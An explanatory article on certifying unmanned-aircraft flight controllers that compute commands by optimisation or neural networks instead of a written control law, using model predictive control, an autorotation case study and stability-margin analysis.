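# Certifying flight controllers that have no explicit control law

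## What is a control law, and when is there none to read?

A flight controller is the computer program that reads an aircraft's sensors and sets its motors and control surfaces, usually many times a second. On most aircraft, it follows a rule that engineers wrote down and studied before the first flight. Some controllers for unmanned aircraft instead contain a mathematical model of the aircraft and a numerical score for good and bad flight. They find each command by solving an optimisation problem during flight, often with a neural network doing part of the calculation. Nobody wrote a rule for turning measurements into commands in these controllers, so an inspector who asks for one gets a model, a scoring function and a search algorithm, or a file of network weights.

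The lack of a written control law matters for certification, the process by which an aviation authority confirms that an aircraft meets its safety requirements. Much of the usual evidence about flight controllers starts from that law. The phrase "no explicit control law" covers several different situations, and what exactly is missing determines whether certification is impossible or the evidence is only harder to produce.

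### Plant, state and feedback

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, which here is the aircraft. The state is the set of numbers that describes the plant at one moment. For an unmanned helicopter descending without engine power, these would include height, speed and rotor speed. A control law is the rule that turns measurements of the plant into commands to its actuators. Each command changes the state, and the next measurement returns information about that change to the controller, which responds to it. This return of information is called feedback, and the plant and controller acting on each other form a closed loop.

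Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, simulate a simple case, a centimetre-scale glider modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. Its state consists of six numbers: two speeds, a rate of rotation, a pitch angle and two coordinates. A single actuator shifts the centre of mass, and every half second the controller chooses a new shift to bring the glider back to a sloping line.

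The simplest control law is proportional, u = −Kx, where x is the deviation from the target, u is the command and K is a fixed number called the gain. Suppose the command adds to the deviation, so that the next value is x⁺ = x + u. Then x⁺ = (1 − K)x. With K = 1/2 the deviation halves at every step, with K = 1 it vanishes in one step, and with K above 2 it grows while flipping sign. An engineer can work this out from K without a test flight, along with how far the gain could drift before the loop became unstable, which is one kind of stability margin. An explicit control law is a formula or table, like this one, that a person can read and analyse before flight. When x contains several numbers, K becomes a matrix and analysing it takes some linear algebra.

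### Commands from an optimisation

Model predictive control (MPC) puts a repeated calculation in place of the rule. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, sets out the cycle in four steps:

1. Estimate the current state.
2. Use a model of the plant to predict where different command sequences would lead, and search for the sequence with the lowest cost that respects all limits.
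3. Apply the first command of that sequence.
4. Measure again, move the window of prediction forward by one step, and repeat.

The number of steps in the window, N, is the prediction horizon, and the algorithm that does the searching is the solver. Written out, the second step is

minimise Φ(x_N) + Σ ℓ(x_i, u_i), for i from 0 to N − 1,
subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i) and to the limits on every x_i and u_i.

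Here f is the model, ℓ is the penalty for a single step, and Φ is a penalty on the final state that represents everything beyond the horizon. The controller is not bound by the later commands in the sequence, because at the next step it computes a new sequence from a new measurement.

The main attraction is that the controller can account for limits. Lee gives the example of a cart that approaches a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at no more than 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 m to stop. A controller that includes this limit in its optimisation, with a long enough horizon, can start braking in time. One that computes a command without the limit and trims it afterwards may command more braking than the cart can deliver. If only 0.15 m of clearance remains, no permitted command can stop the cart before the wall. The optimisation problem then has no solution, so the designer must have specified another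 response.

A smaller example can be solved by hand. Keep the plant x⁺ = x + u, look one step ahead, and choose u to minimise

(x + u)² + u²,

with u restricted to the range −1 to 1. The first term penalises the error left over after the command and the second penalises effort. The slope of this cost with respect to u is 2(x + u) + 2u, which is zero at u = −x/2. Since the cost is a parabola in u, the best permitted command is the permitted value nearest to −x/2. So the answer is u = −x/2 while x lies between −2 and 2, u = −1 for larger x, and u = 1 for smaller. From x = 3, the controller commands −1, then −1 again, then −0.5, and the error goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0.5.

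The optimisation was unnecessary, because a proportional law with K = 1/2, clipped at the limits, gives exactly the same commands. Clipping gives the right answer here because there is only one command and one step. Lee warns that clipping is not generally the same as optimising under the limits, since a clipped command leads to different future states from those in the plan.

The formula can also reveal mistakes that are hard to see in the cost function. Lee works out a slightly more general case without limits, with plant x⁺ = ax + u, a weight r on effort and a weight s on the next error. The answer is u = −as/(r + s)·x, which reduces to −x/2 when a = 1 and r = s. For an unstable plant with a = 2, and weights r = 1 and s = 0.5, the cost function penalises both error and effort, but substituting the command into the plant equation gives x⁺ = ar/(r + s)·x, or about 1.33x, so the error grows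 by a third at every step.

### Three meanings of "no explicit control law"

Suppose first that the solver always finds the exact optimum. Then, wherever the problem has a solution, each state has one command, provided a fixed rule chooses among any commands that tie for best. This defines a function from states to commands. *Time Distributed Optimization for Model Predictive Control* (Liao-McPherson, Nicotra and Kolmanovsky, 2019) calls this ideal form of MPC "an implicitly defined static feedback law", static because the command depends only on the present state. Anyone can pick such a state, run the solver and get the same command every time, but they have no single expression that covers all the states.

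Sometimes that expression is readily available. With a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear limits, the law consists of pieces, each a linear formula plus a constant, and the example above has three. But Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) point out in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, which soon makes the table of pieces too large to compute or store.

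In a trained neural network the position is nearly the reverse. The formula exists, down to the last digit, and tells a reader almost nothing. The three-piece law can itself be written as a network with two nodes:

u = 1 − max(0, 1 + x/2) + max(0, x/2 − 1).

Kessler and colleagues train a network for their glider with six inputs, hidden layers of six, four and one nodes, and one output. With an offset at every node, it has 77 numbers. The network imitates a PID controller, a standard design that combines the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change, using three gains that a person can read. Even in a network this small, none of the 77 numbers corresponds to one of those gains. They were fitted to 216 recorded commands, and many other sets of 77 would have fitted about as well. A 
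program that checks networks may still work well on a formula that no person can interpret, so being unreadable is a less serious defect than being impossible to analyse.

The remaining case arises when the computer runs out of time. Many solvers improve a guess step by step, and on a small processor there may be time for only a few steps before the next command is due. The usual remedy is a warm start: the solver begins from its previous answer. Take the scalar example again, with a solver whose every step halves the distance between its guess and the exact answer −x/2, and allow it one step per cycle. As long as the result stays within the limits, the command is

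u = (previous u)/2 − x/4.

At x = 1 the exact command is −0.5. This controller sends −0.25 if the previous command was 0, −0.75 if it was −1, and 0.25 if it was 1. The last of these increases the error from 1 to 1.25. So no function, written or unwritten, gives the command from the plant's state alone. The closed loop also behaves differently. Under the exact law, the error halves at each step and never crosses zero. Under this controller, starting at x = 1 with a previous command of 0, the error goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.44 and 0.17, then falls just below zero and reaches −0.09 a step later.

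Liao-McPherson and colleagues analyse this arrangement as two coupled systems, the plant and the optimiser, each with its own state. They prove that both converge if the plant starts close enough to its target and the optimiser's first guess is accurate enough. Their theory covers the real-time iteration, a widely used scheme that takes one solver step per sample and has run on engines, cranes and race cars.

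A controller with memory can still be analysed. A PID controller stores a running total of past errors, and the update rule above fits on one line. In a full-sized solver, however, the memory holds an entire planned trajectory and auxiliary numbers for the constraints, and the update rule is the whole algorithm. This is probably the common case in flight. Lee notes that when the model is nonlinear, solvers usually find only a local optimum, whose quality depends on the starting point and the time available. The function that defines exact MPC is therefore often an idealisation of what the aircraft runs.

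### Where the network sits

*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that NASA and Boeing ran from 1999 to 2009 on a modified F-15B. In the second phase, flown from 2006 to 2008, a neural network corrected a conventional control law, adjusting itself in flight to compensate for damage and faults. It improved pitch control under simulated structural damage. Results with control-surface faults were mixed, and included occasional roll oscillations caused by the interaction between the pilot and the controller. In MPC, a network can be used in the prediction model, in the solver, or in place of the whole calculation.

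A neural network can serve as the prediction model, f in the formulation above, either alone or as a correction to a model from physics. *Energy-based Regularization for Learning Residual Dynamics in Neural MPC* (2026) describes an aerial robot that uses such a network and can fly in any orientation. The network has a single hidden layer of 32 nodes and was trained on data from 15 minutes of flight. The controller still finds its commands by optimisation, so the control law remains implicit, and an error in the network becomes an error in the prediction. The robot uses a real-time iteration solver, so its commands also depend on solver memory.

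A neural network can do all or part of the solver's search. *Firing Rate Neural Network Implementations of Model Predictive Control* (Gill and Li, 2026), which is about how brains might plan, derives a network that does all of it. The derivation uses only the model, the cost and the limits, with no training. The network has one neuron per constraint, and the neurons feed back on one another until their values settle. In the scalar example, there are two neurons, one for each limit on u. While x lies between −2 and 2, both settle at zero and the command is −x/2. At x = 3, the neuron for the lower limit settles at 2, which adds 0.5 to the unlimited command of −1.5 and gives −1, the lower limit. Every weight in this network has a known meaning, so the presence of a neural network does not by itself make a controller unreadable. The result assumes that the network settles much faster than the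 measurements change; otherwise, the neuron values become another memory in the controller.

A network may do only part of the solver's work, supplying the starting guess and leaving the search to a conventional algorithm, as in *π-MPPI* (2025), a controller for fixed-wing aircraft. If the problem has one optimum and the solver runs until it converges, a bad guess only makes the search take longer, but the guess affects the command if the solver stops early.

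Finally, a network can replace the whole calculation. Engineers run the MPC offline on many states, record the commands, and train a network to reproduce them. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives speed and a constant running time as the main reasons, and reports that few such controllers have run on hardware. The network eliminates the need for the solver, with its memory use and uncertain timing, but it is an unreadable formula that only approximates the original law.

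A regulator has already reviewed substitutes of this kind, though not in aviation. Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, trained networks to copy an MPC algorithm that sets insulin doses every five minutes for people with type 1 diabetes. Two of the networks were cleared for clinical testing, the first neural-network controllers cleared for direct insulin dosing in people. This suggests that regulators need not reject such controllers outright, but clearance for a trial is well short of approval for general use, and a flight controller must act far more often than every five minutes.

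### What certification asks for

Certification has three parts that are easy to confuse. A requirement is a condition the aircraft must meet. A means of compliance is a method the authority accepts for showing that the aircraft meets it, and the evidence is what the applicant gets by applying that method. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), the European Union's basic law on civil aviation safety, distinguishes requirements from means of compliance by providing for detailed technical standards as "a means of compliance" with its rules.

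Suppose an authority required that, in the scalar example, an error that starts at 3 or less never exceed 3, and accepted a mathematical proof as evidence. The proof for the exact law is short, because the error halves between −2 and 2 and shrinks by 1 outside that range. The solver that stops after one step also meets the requirement, but its proof has to cover every remembered command from −1 to 1 as well as every state. A proof for a trained copy must first establish how far its commands can differ from the exact ones. If the authority instead required the error to shrink at every step, the exact law would still pass, but the one-step solver would fail, as the rise from 1 to 1.25 showed.

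The word "certified" has a narrower meaning in the literature on solvers. Castillo and colleagues explain that it means someone has proved that the solver's answer lies within a stated tolerance of the true optimum. Such a proof could form part of the evidence for certifying an aircraft, but it does not establish that the optimum is a safe command, as the growing error under a sensible-looking cost function illustrates.

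Authorities also make two kinds of decision. Approval of a design, normally a type certificate for an aircraft, applies to every aircraft built to that design. Authorisation of an operation allows a particular operator to make particular flights under stated conditions. The European regulation treats design and operation as separate activities and requires authorities to keep checking that the requirements behind a certificate are still met. An operator who asks to fly an unmanned aircraft over empty sea can base part of the safety argument on the absence of people below, while a designer who seeks approval for the controller itself has to show how it behaves.

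## What does such a controller look like on an unmanned aircraft?

When the engine of a small unmanned helicopter fails, the flight may last only a few more seconds, too short a time for a person on the ground to take over reliably. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control With Neural Network Optimization for Autonomous Autorotation* (Dalamagkidis, Valavanis and Piegl, 2011) describes a controller for this emergency that is small enough to examine piece by piece. It contains a model of the falling helicopter, a cost function and three kinds of limit, and a neural network uses them to search for the best blade angles during the descent.

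### Landing without an engine

A helicopter that loses its engine can keep its rotor turning by descending, which is called autorotation. Air flowing up through the rotor turns it as wind turns a windmill, and the turning rotor slows the fall. The descent settles at a steady speed once the air adds energy to the rotor as fast as drag on the blades removes it.

That speed can be too high for a safe landing, so shortly before touchdown the pilot raises the collective pitch, the angle of all the main rotor's blades together. This increases thrust and slows the descent, but it also slows the rotor, because the extra thrust draws on the energy stored in its rotation. Pilots call this maneuver the flare. If it starts too early, the rotor runs out of energy while the helicopter is still in the air, and if it starts too late, there is no time to brake.

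Engineers had computed ideal autorotations since the 1970s, but not during the descent. In 2005 Aponso, Bachelder and Lee calculated the whole trajectory before the manoeuvre began, and had to add a rule that forced the flare at 30 feet because their model did not match the simulator. In 2008 one group trained a controller on a pilot's recorded landings and flew it on a small helicopter. Another used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and had a success rate of about 80%. Dalamagkidis and his co-authors wanted a controller that would replan throughout the descent and, when moved to another helicopter, would need a new model but no retraining.

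### The model and its limits

The state consists of three numbers: the sink rate v, the height z and the rotor speed Ω. The only command is the collective pitch. A separate controller, which may be the helicopter's normal one, keeps the aircraft level and stops it from drifting, so that it comes straight down. In outline, the model is

dv/dt = g − (T + D)/M,
dz/dt = −v,
dΩ/dt = (Q_air − Q_drag)/I.

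Here g is the acceleration of gravity, M the helicopter's mass, T the rotor's thrust and D the drag on the falling body. Q_air is the torque the airflow exerts on the rotor, Q_drag is the torque lost to blade drag, and I is the rotor's moment of inertia. T and Q_air depend on the collective pitch.

The model leaves out two effects that the test simulator includes, so the tests involve some mismatch between model and plant. The first is the delay in the airflow through the rotor after a change in thrust. Sensors generally cannot measure this in flight, so the model uses the steady value. The second is ground effect, the extra thrust a rotor produces close to the ground. The helicopter's parameters came from direct measurement, manufacturer data and "expert estimates". For an inspector, these parameters would be as much a part of the controller as its code, because a wrong rotor inertia gives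 a wrong prediction.

The collective pitch must stay within its actuator's range, and the blades must not stall. Stall happens when a slowing rotor needs so steep a blade angle that the airflow separates and lift collapses. The blade loading coefficient measures how close the blades are to stalling. It is roughly the thrust relative to what the blades could produce at their current speed. Textbooks put the onset of stall between 0.12 and 0.14. Dalamagkidis and colleagues set the limit at 0.125 and call it conservative, although it is slightly above the bottom of that range.

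The remaining limit protects the rotor from turning too fast. The obvious constraint would keep Ω below some multiple of its normal value, typically between 1.05 and 1.25, but this causes a problem when the helicopter is falling faster than its steady autorotation speed. A sudden increase in collective pitch then speeds the rotor up at first, so the optimiser would correctly predict an overspeed and lower the collective, which lets the helicopter fall faster still. The designers therefore required the rate of change of Ω to be zero or negative near the limit, which forces the controller to raise the collective and slow the descent. A reviewer who compared the original constraint with the requirement "do not overspeed the rotor" would have found nothing wrong, because the fault appeared only in the commands that the search derived from the constraint.

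### A cost function built on impact energy

This controller's main aim is to avoid killing anyone underneath the helicopter. Saving the aircraft, the goal of most earlier work, comes second. Estimates of how much impact energy kills a person vary widely. One range-safety study put the chance of death at 10% for a one-pound object carrying 50 joules (J) and above 90% beyond 200 J. Another gave about 1,200 J and 3,500 J for a thousand-pound object striking the torso. The designers used the strictest limit they found, 15 J, which comes from an argument that debris with that much energy or less does not kill.

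The helicopter weighs about 3 kg, so 15 J of kinetic energy corresponds to a fall at 3.2 m/s. The cost function penalises the sink rate, in metres per second, whenever it exceeds 1.25 times the height in metres. This threshold is about 3 m/s at a height of 2.5 m, which is above nearly everyone's head, and it decreases as the helicopter descends. Another term penalises large commands. The designers found one scaling constant by trial and error.

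The prediction horizon is shorter than five steps, so the controller cannot plan the landing while it is still at 120 m. Instead, the sloping line in the cost function specifies in advance how the sink rate should fall with height, and the optimisation computes how to follow that line within the limits.

The 15 J figure is an incomplete measure of safety because it counts the energy of the falling mass but not that of the spinning rotor, whose blades can injure a person at any sink rate. Dalamagkidis and colleagues note that impact energy correlates poorly with deaths in accident data and that the shape of the aircraft may also matter.

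### A network without training data

The network that solves the optimisation belongs to a family designed by Xia and colleagues. Let u be the planned sequence of collective commands, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let L(u) be its cost. Write the stall and overspeed limits as C(u) ≤ 0. The network has one value for each planned command and one value, χ, for each of these limits. At every iteration they change by

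Δu = γ(−u + [u − dL/du − (dC/du)χ]⁺),
Δχ = γ(−χ + [χ + C(u)]⁺).

The brackets with a plus sign mean that values are clipped, so u stays between 0 and 1 and χ cannot become negative. The commands move in the direction that lowers the cost. If they break a limit, the χ for that limit grows and pushes them back. Once u and χ stop changing, u meets the standard mathematical conditions for an optimum. The companion article, *Autonomous Autorotation of Unmanned Rotorcraft using Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Dalamagkidis, Valavanis and Piegl, 2010), has a minus sign before C(u), but χ grows on a violation only if the sign is a plus.

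In the scalar example from the previous section, with the plant at x = 1, the slope of the cost is 4u + 2 and the optimum is u = −0.5. Near the optimum the clipping has no effect and the rule becomes Δu = −γ(4u + 2). With γ = 0.1, a guess of −0.4 moves to −0.44, then to −0.464, and its distance from the optimum shrinks by 40% at each iteration. With γ = 0.5, the same guess moves to −0.6, then back to −0.4, and keeps alternating between the two.

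The network learns nothing from data, although its designers call γ the learning rate. γ sets the size of each step, and every other coefficient comes from the model, the cost function and the limits. The 2010 article lists the absence of training as an advantage. Certifiers don't have to ask questions about training, such as whether the data covered enough flight conditions. They instead have to examine the model and whether the network settles in time.

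Xia and colleagues proved that the network settles from any starting point if the problem is convex. Roughly, this means the cost is shaped like a single bowl and the permitted region has no dents, so the search cannot end in a false minimum. They also proved it for some nonconvex problems. However, the proof treats the network as a continuous process, while a processor takes steps of finite size. The example with γ = 0.5 never settles, even though its problem is convex.

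Clipping keeps every command within the actuator's range, even if the network is far from settled. But the stall and overspeed limits act only through χ, so a network that stops before it settles can send a command that breaks them.

### Two loops and one memory

The outer loop runs 10 to 20 times a second. It reads the sensors and uses an extended Kalman filter to combine the noisy measurements with the model's predictions. The inner loop then iterates the network up to 3,000 times a second. When the inner loop's time runs out, the controller sends the first command of the planned sequence to the rotor and keeps the rest as the starting point for the next run. This warm start gives the controller a memory, which affects stability (see the next section).

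The network's advantage is speed. Conventional solvers use a matrix of second derivatives, and their computation grows with the cube or fourth power of the horizon length. The network uses only first derivatives, and much of its work can run in parallel. On a 2005 desktop processor slowed to 1 GHz, one iteration took 190 microseconds, so more than 500 iterations fit between commands sent at 10 Hz.

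In the 2010 article, Dalamagkidis and colleagues simulated an earlier version of the controller flying a much larger helicopter, the 1,360 kg OH-58A, with a horizon of ten steps and 150 iterations per command. On the same kind of slowed processor, an iteration took 0.88 milliseconds, so at 10 Hz the computer could have completed only 113 of the 150 in real time. Raising the number of iterations from 150 to 1,500 hardly changed the descent, which suggests that somewhat fewer than 150 might also have been enough.

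### The simulated descents

The 2011 tests use a model of the Thundertiger Raptor 30v2, a petrol-driven radio-controlled helicopter. In the main test, the helicopter starts at 120 m with perfect sensors and receives ten commands a second. It falls freely until the rotor reaches its speed limit. The controller then holds the rotor at that limit, and the helicopter descends steadily at about 6.9 m/s. At about 9 m, the collective pitch begins to rise. The sink rate drops to 3 m/s by about 2.5 m, and the helicopter touches down two seconds later at 0.8 m/s. Its kinetic energy is about 71 J in the steady descent, 14 J at 2.5 m and 1 J on landing.

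The line in the cost function crosses 6.9 m/s at a height of 5.5 m, so the controller starts to brake about half a second before the penalty would apply, presumably because it predicts the crossing. The landing is slightly less smooth than the final figure suggests. The sink rate had fallen to 0.3 m/s, but it rose again over the last half metre because the blades had reached their stall limit.

Dalamagkidis and colleagues then varied the conditions:

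- **Sensor noise.** They added random errors with standard deviations of 0.24 m/s in sink rate, 1.55 m in height and 18 revolutions per minute in rotor speed. The controller made many more corrections, but the path stayed almost the same.
- **Starting height.** From above 30 m, every descent ended in the same way. From 10 m the rotor had less time to gain speed, and the helicopter touched down at close to 1 m/s.
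- **Delay.** For up to 3 seconds after the engine failure the controller kept the blade angle for hovering, which quickly drains the rotor. The effect resembled a start from a lower height.
- **Command rate.** Going from 10 to 20 or 30 commands a second made little difference.

These results are encouraging for a controller whose model omits two known effects, but they all come from simulations of a purely vertical descent. The 2010 article lists wind among the scenarios still to test. It also reports that one run with the OH-58A ended early because noisy measurements indicated that the helicopter had already reached the ground.

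The descent has three phases, in which the helicopter falls freely, holds its rotor speed, and then follows the line to the ground. An engineer could write these phases as explicit rules, and others have done something similar. *A Real Time Expert Control System for Helicopter Autorotation* (2014) presents a multi-phase control law that uses the estimated time to impact to shape the flare, and evaluates it in simulation. *Flight Dynamic Modeling and Control of an Unmanned Helicopter During Autonomous Autorotation* reports real autorotation landings of a small unmanned helicopter under a tuned PID controller. Autorotation therefore does not require an implicit control law. An applicant would choose one for its handling of limits and its easy transfer to other helicopters, and would have to weigh those benefits against the extra evidence needed to certify it.

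### Does the network reach the optimum?

The convergence proof requires a convex problem, and the designers acknowledge that theirs is not guaranteed to be convex. They drew 28,000 random samples, 500 at a time, and recorded for each the longest prediction horizon at which the problem still passed a convexity test. The worst cases combined high sink rates with high collective pitch, commands that the stall limit would normally rule out. Even in those cases, the problem stayed convex up to a horizon of five steps, longer than the one they used.

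This evidence is useful but weaker than a proof. If 500 random samples contain no failure, the true failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. For 28,000 samples drawn from a single set of conditions, that upper limit would be about 1 in 9,000. Random samples also rarely land in narrow regions, such as those near the changes from one phase of the descent to the next, where the designers expect convexity to fail.

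The designers examined convergence more directly by measuring how much the network's output still varied during the last fifth of each run. In most runs, the collective pitch settled to within a small fraction of a degree in 10 to 20 iterations. The network may not have converged, for up to three commands in a row, when the controller first raised the collective to protect the rotor, when it began to brake for the landing, and once shortly before touchdown, when the blades reached their stall limit. A larger γ helped when the controller first raised the collective but made things worse during the final braking, so the designers suggest varying γ over the descent.

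At 10 Hz, three commands last 0.3 seconds, and a helicopter descending at 6.9 m/s falls about two metres in that time. Dalamagkidis and colleagues judge that this did not significantly affect the trajectory, and their simulated landings support that judgement. Still, the doubtful commands cluster when the nature of the descent changes and when a limit is active, and a safety argument would have to cover especially those moments. The designers left the conditions for guaranteed convergence to future work and expected them to depend on the helicopter and the controller's settings.

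Neither article discusses how an authority might certify the controller. On the risk of flying, the designers argued in 2011 that a helicopter that comes down gently should be able to operate under fewer restrictions and fit more easily into national airspace. *Autonomous Vertical Autorotation for Unmanned Helicopters* (Dalamagkidis, 2009), the dissertation behind the work, attributes the slow civil adoption of small unmanned aircraft mostly to regulatory problems that stem from safety concerns. Showing that the controller works is a separate matter from getting regulatory credit for such a landing system, which depends on the rules for unmanned aircraft.

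The designers wanted the emergency system to have its own processor, memory and power supply, so that a fault in the normal flight controller could not disable it. The system was meant to take over only after a failure, so an error in its optimisation would do harm only if the engine had really failed or the fault detector had triggered a landing by mistake.

### Two designs that do use training

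In *Neural Network Design and Training for Longitudinal Flight Control*, Ducard and Carughi (2024) replaced the whole optimisation with trained networks. Their drone takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its propellers forward to fly like an aeroplane. An existing MPC controller could fly it, but produced only 20 commands a second on the onboard computer. They simulated a thousand flights under that controller, collected 8,458,000 pairs of inputs and outputs, and trained two networks on them, one for thrust and attitude and one for the tilt of the propellers. Together the networks have about 47,000 parameters. The new controller needs a quarter of the computing time and runs 50 times a second.

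In a simulated acceleration and deceleration that was not among the training flights, the networks' average velocity error was 0.67 m/s, against 0.69 m/s for the MPC controller they copied. However, the networks ran more often than the MPC controller, and the designers had added a separate correction to the thrust, so the comparison is weak evidence of how faithful the copy is. Fidelity was also a poor guide to performance, since a network that reproduced the MPC outputs more closely on test data tracked the velocity less well in simulated flight.

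The networks also failed to copy the MPC controller's limit on how fast the propellers could tilt. Tilt rate was not among their learned outputs, and under some disturbances they could exceed the limit. Ducard and Carughi added a conventional limiter to the version that flew. The drone switched successfully between its two modes in real flight at up to 10 m/s. It also drifted sideways, probably because of wind, which the networks had not learned to handle because their training covered only flight in a single vertical plane.

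*Real-time Neural MPC* (Salzmann, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a quadrotor controller that keeps the optimisation and uses a trained network in the prediction model to correct a simple physical model for the effects of aerodynamic forces. A conventional solver takes one step per command. Running a large network inside the solver is slow, so the solver uses a simple local approximation of the network around the current plan, which the computer can prepare in parallel. On a circular course at up to 10 m/s, the average position error fell from 321 mm with the physical model alone to 59 mm with the network added. On a figure-of-eight course at up to 14 m/s, it fell from 359 mm to 117 mm.

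They also flew the same kind of network built directly into the solver, without the approximation. The quadrotor crashed on both courses because each optimisation took too long. A review of the network's accuracy alone would have missed this cause, since nothing was wrong with the network's design. The autorotation controller also depends on computing time, but its designers could reduce the computation by shortening the horizon.

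These three controllers keep their network weights fixed in flight, but many neural flight controllers adjust theirs. Emami and colleagues mention networks that optimise online and networks that imitate other controllers, but their 2026 book mainly covers designs in which a network is part of the feedback, often adjusting as the aircraft flies. They divide these into indirect designs, where the network estimates unknown parts of the aircraft's behaviour, and direct designs, where it shapes the command. Direct designs are simple and need little computation, but fast learning can drive actuators to their limits and excite motions that the model leaves out. They add that controllers made up entirely of a single network often lacked a solid mathematical basis for stability. After its F-15 flights, NASA started a further project in 2009 to develop adaptive controllers and thorough methods of verifying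 them.

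## How is a control law shown to be stable, and what is lost without one?

A closed loop is stable if the aircraft returns to its steady condition after a small disturbance and stays close to that condition as it does so. With a written control law, engineers can establish most of this by calculation. Rushby describes the usual sequence in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*. Designers verify the controller against a model of the aircraft, using margins to cover errors in the model. They then show that the software implements exactly the specified algorithm, and validate the result in flight.

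### The conventional route

An aircraft's equations of motion are nonlinear, so the calculation starts from one steady flight condition, such as level flight at a given speed and height. Small deviations x from that condition approximately follow the linear equation x⁺ = Ax + Bu. Substituting the control law u = −Kx gives x⁺ = (A − BK)x. The eigenvalues of A − BK are the closed-loop poles, and each pole is the factor by which one pattern of motion grows or shrinks per step. The loop is stable if every pole has magnitude below 1.

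For the scalar plant x⁺ = x + u with u = −0.5x, the only pole is 0.5. If the actuator responds g times as strongly as modeled, then x⁺ = (1 − g/2)x, which is stable for g between 0 and 4. The gain can rise fourfold before the loop becomes unstable, which is a gain margin of 12 decibels (dB), since 20 log₁₀ 4 ≈ 12. The phase margin expresses the delay the loop can tolerate as an angle, measured at the frequency where a signal returns around the loop at its original size. Here it is about 75 degrees, or 2.6 steps, so the loop remains stable if commands arrive two steps late but not three.

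The customary minimum stability margins are 6 dB of gain, which is a doubling, and 45 degrees of phase. *An Investigation of Rotorcraft Stability-Phase Margin Requirements in Hover*, by Blanken, Lusardi and colleagues, traces these figures to SAE AS94900, an industry specification for flight control systems. The specification requires the full margins at the worst flight condition, and at least half of them when the main aerodynamic coefficients are wrong by up to 20%. The paper describes the figures as historical rules of thumb with little published data behind them. The CH-53K, a heavy-lift helicopter, received a waiver from the margin requirement for flight with external loads.

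Their own experiment supports setting a minimum margin, though not necessarily that exact one. Ten test pilots flew simulated rotorcraft with progressively smaller margins. For a utility helicopter, lowering the phase margin from 55 to 24 degrees more than doubled the bandwidth over which the controller could reject disturbances. But with margins of 20 to 23 degrees, pilots found the oscillations objectionable. The older military specification, the Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008), covers piloted aircraft and refers new designs to AS94900, so applying the same figures to an unmanned aircraft is partly custom.

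One set of gains rarely suits the whole flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and loadings at which an aircraft may fly. Akhrif and Bérard describe the traditional solution, gain scheduling, in which engineers design gains at several operating points and interpolate between them. Rushby writes that there are up to 30 schedules in many cases, and that each needs certifying.

The remaining task is clearance, which means showing that the control law meets its stability and handling criteria throughout the envelope. In *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, Bates, Mannchen and colleagues describe how European manufacturers do this. Engineers place a grid over the envelope and, at each point, test every combination of extreme values of uncertain quantities such as mass and centre of gravity. Five uncertain quantities give 32 combinations per point, and each further quantity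 doubles the number. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on COFCLUO, a European research project on clearance, also describes Airbus as using mainly grids and random sampling.

Testing a grid of parameter values can miss the worst case. Bates and colleagues compared the standard procedure with µ-analysis, which bounds the effect of all parameter values within a range, on the pitch control law of a research Harrier. In three of seven flight conditions, the worst combination included values between the limits of their ranges rather than at them, so testing only the limits gave optimistic results. At one condition with all loops varied together, the standard test gave margins of 15.5 dB and 41 degrees, while µ-analysis gave 14.0 dB and 38 degrees, although part of the difference came from slightly different test regions.

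A more serious failure occurred on the F/A-18 Hornet, which under its original control law could enter a "falling leaf", an out-of-control motion with large coupled oscillations in roll and yaw. Extensive validation before the aircraft entered service had not revealed the problem. The US Navy and Boeing revised the law in 2001, adding sideslip feedback, and flight tests showed that the revision suppressed the motion. Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas later compared the two laws on a simplified model in *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode*. At the worst of eight flight conditions, the rudder loop had margins of 20.8 dB and 69 degrees under the original law, and 20.5 dB and 70 degrees under the revised one. Both laws passed the customary test in every loop. The revised law had a clear advantage only in an analysis that allowed modelling errors to couple the control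 channels, and no linear model could reproduce the falling leaf itself.

Conventional aircraft are therefore cleared on strong local evidence connected by engineering judgement, without a complete proof of stability. An implicit control law should be compared with that same standard.

### One solver step per cycle

Now replace the formula u = −0.5x with a solver that runs out of time. The slope of the cost (x + u)² + u² with respect to u is 2x + 4u, so a solver that starts from the previous command v and takes one gradient step per cycle sends

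u = v − η(2x + 4v),

where η is the step size, the counterpart of γ in the autorotation controller's network. Ignore limits on u for the moment. At x = 1 with η = 0.1, the solver sends −0.2 if the previous command was 0, and −0.5 if it was −0.5. One state again yields two commands, so there is no gain K to substitute into the plant equation.

The solver can first be examined alone, with x held fixed. Adding x/2 to both sides of the update gives

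u + x/2 = (1 − 4η)(v + x/2).

Each step multiplies the distance from the exact answer, −x/2, by 1 − 4η. The distance shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, which means η is between 0 and 0.5.

In flight, x changes as the solver works. Combining the update with the plant equation gives

x⁺ = (1 − 2η)x + (1 − 4η)v,
v⁺ = −2ηx + (1 − 4η)v.

The closed loop now has two state variables, the plant's x and the remembered v, and its two poles are the solutions of

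λ² − (2 − 6η)λ + (1 − 4η) = 0.

A quadratic λ² − aλ + b has both roots inside the unit circle exactly when b lies between −1 and 1 and both 1 − a + b and 1 + a + b are positive. Here the condition on b again requires η to be between 0 and 0.5. In that range 1 − a + b, which equals 2η, is always positive, but 1 + a + b equals 4 − 10η, which is positive only if η is below 0.4. The closed loop is therefore stable for η between 0 and 0.4, which is narrower than the range required for the solver alone.

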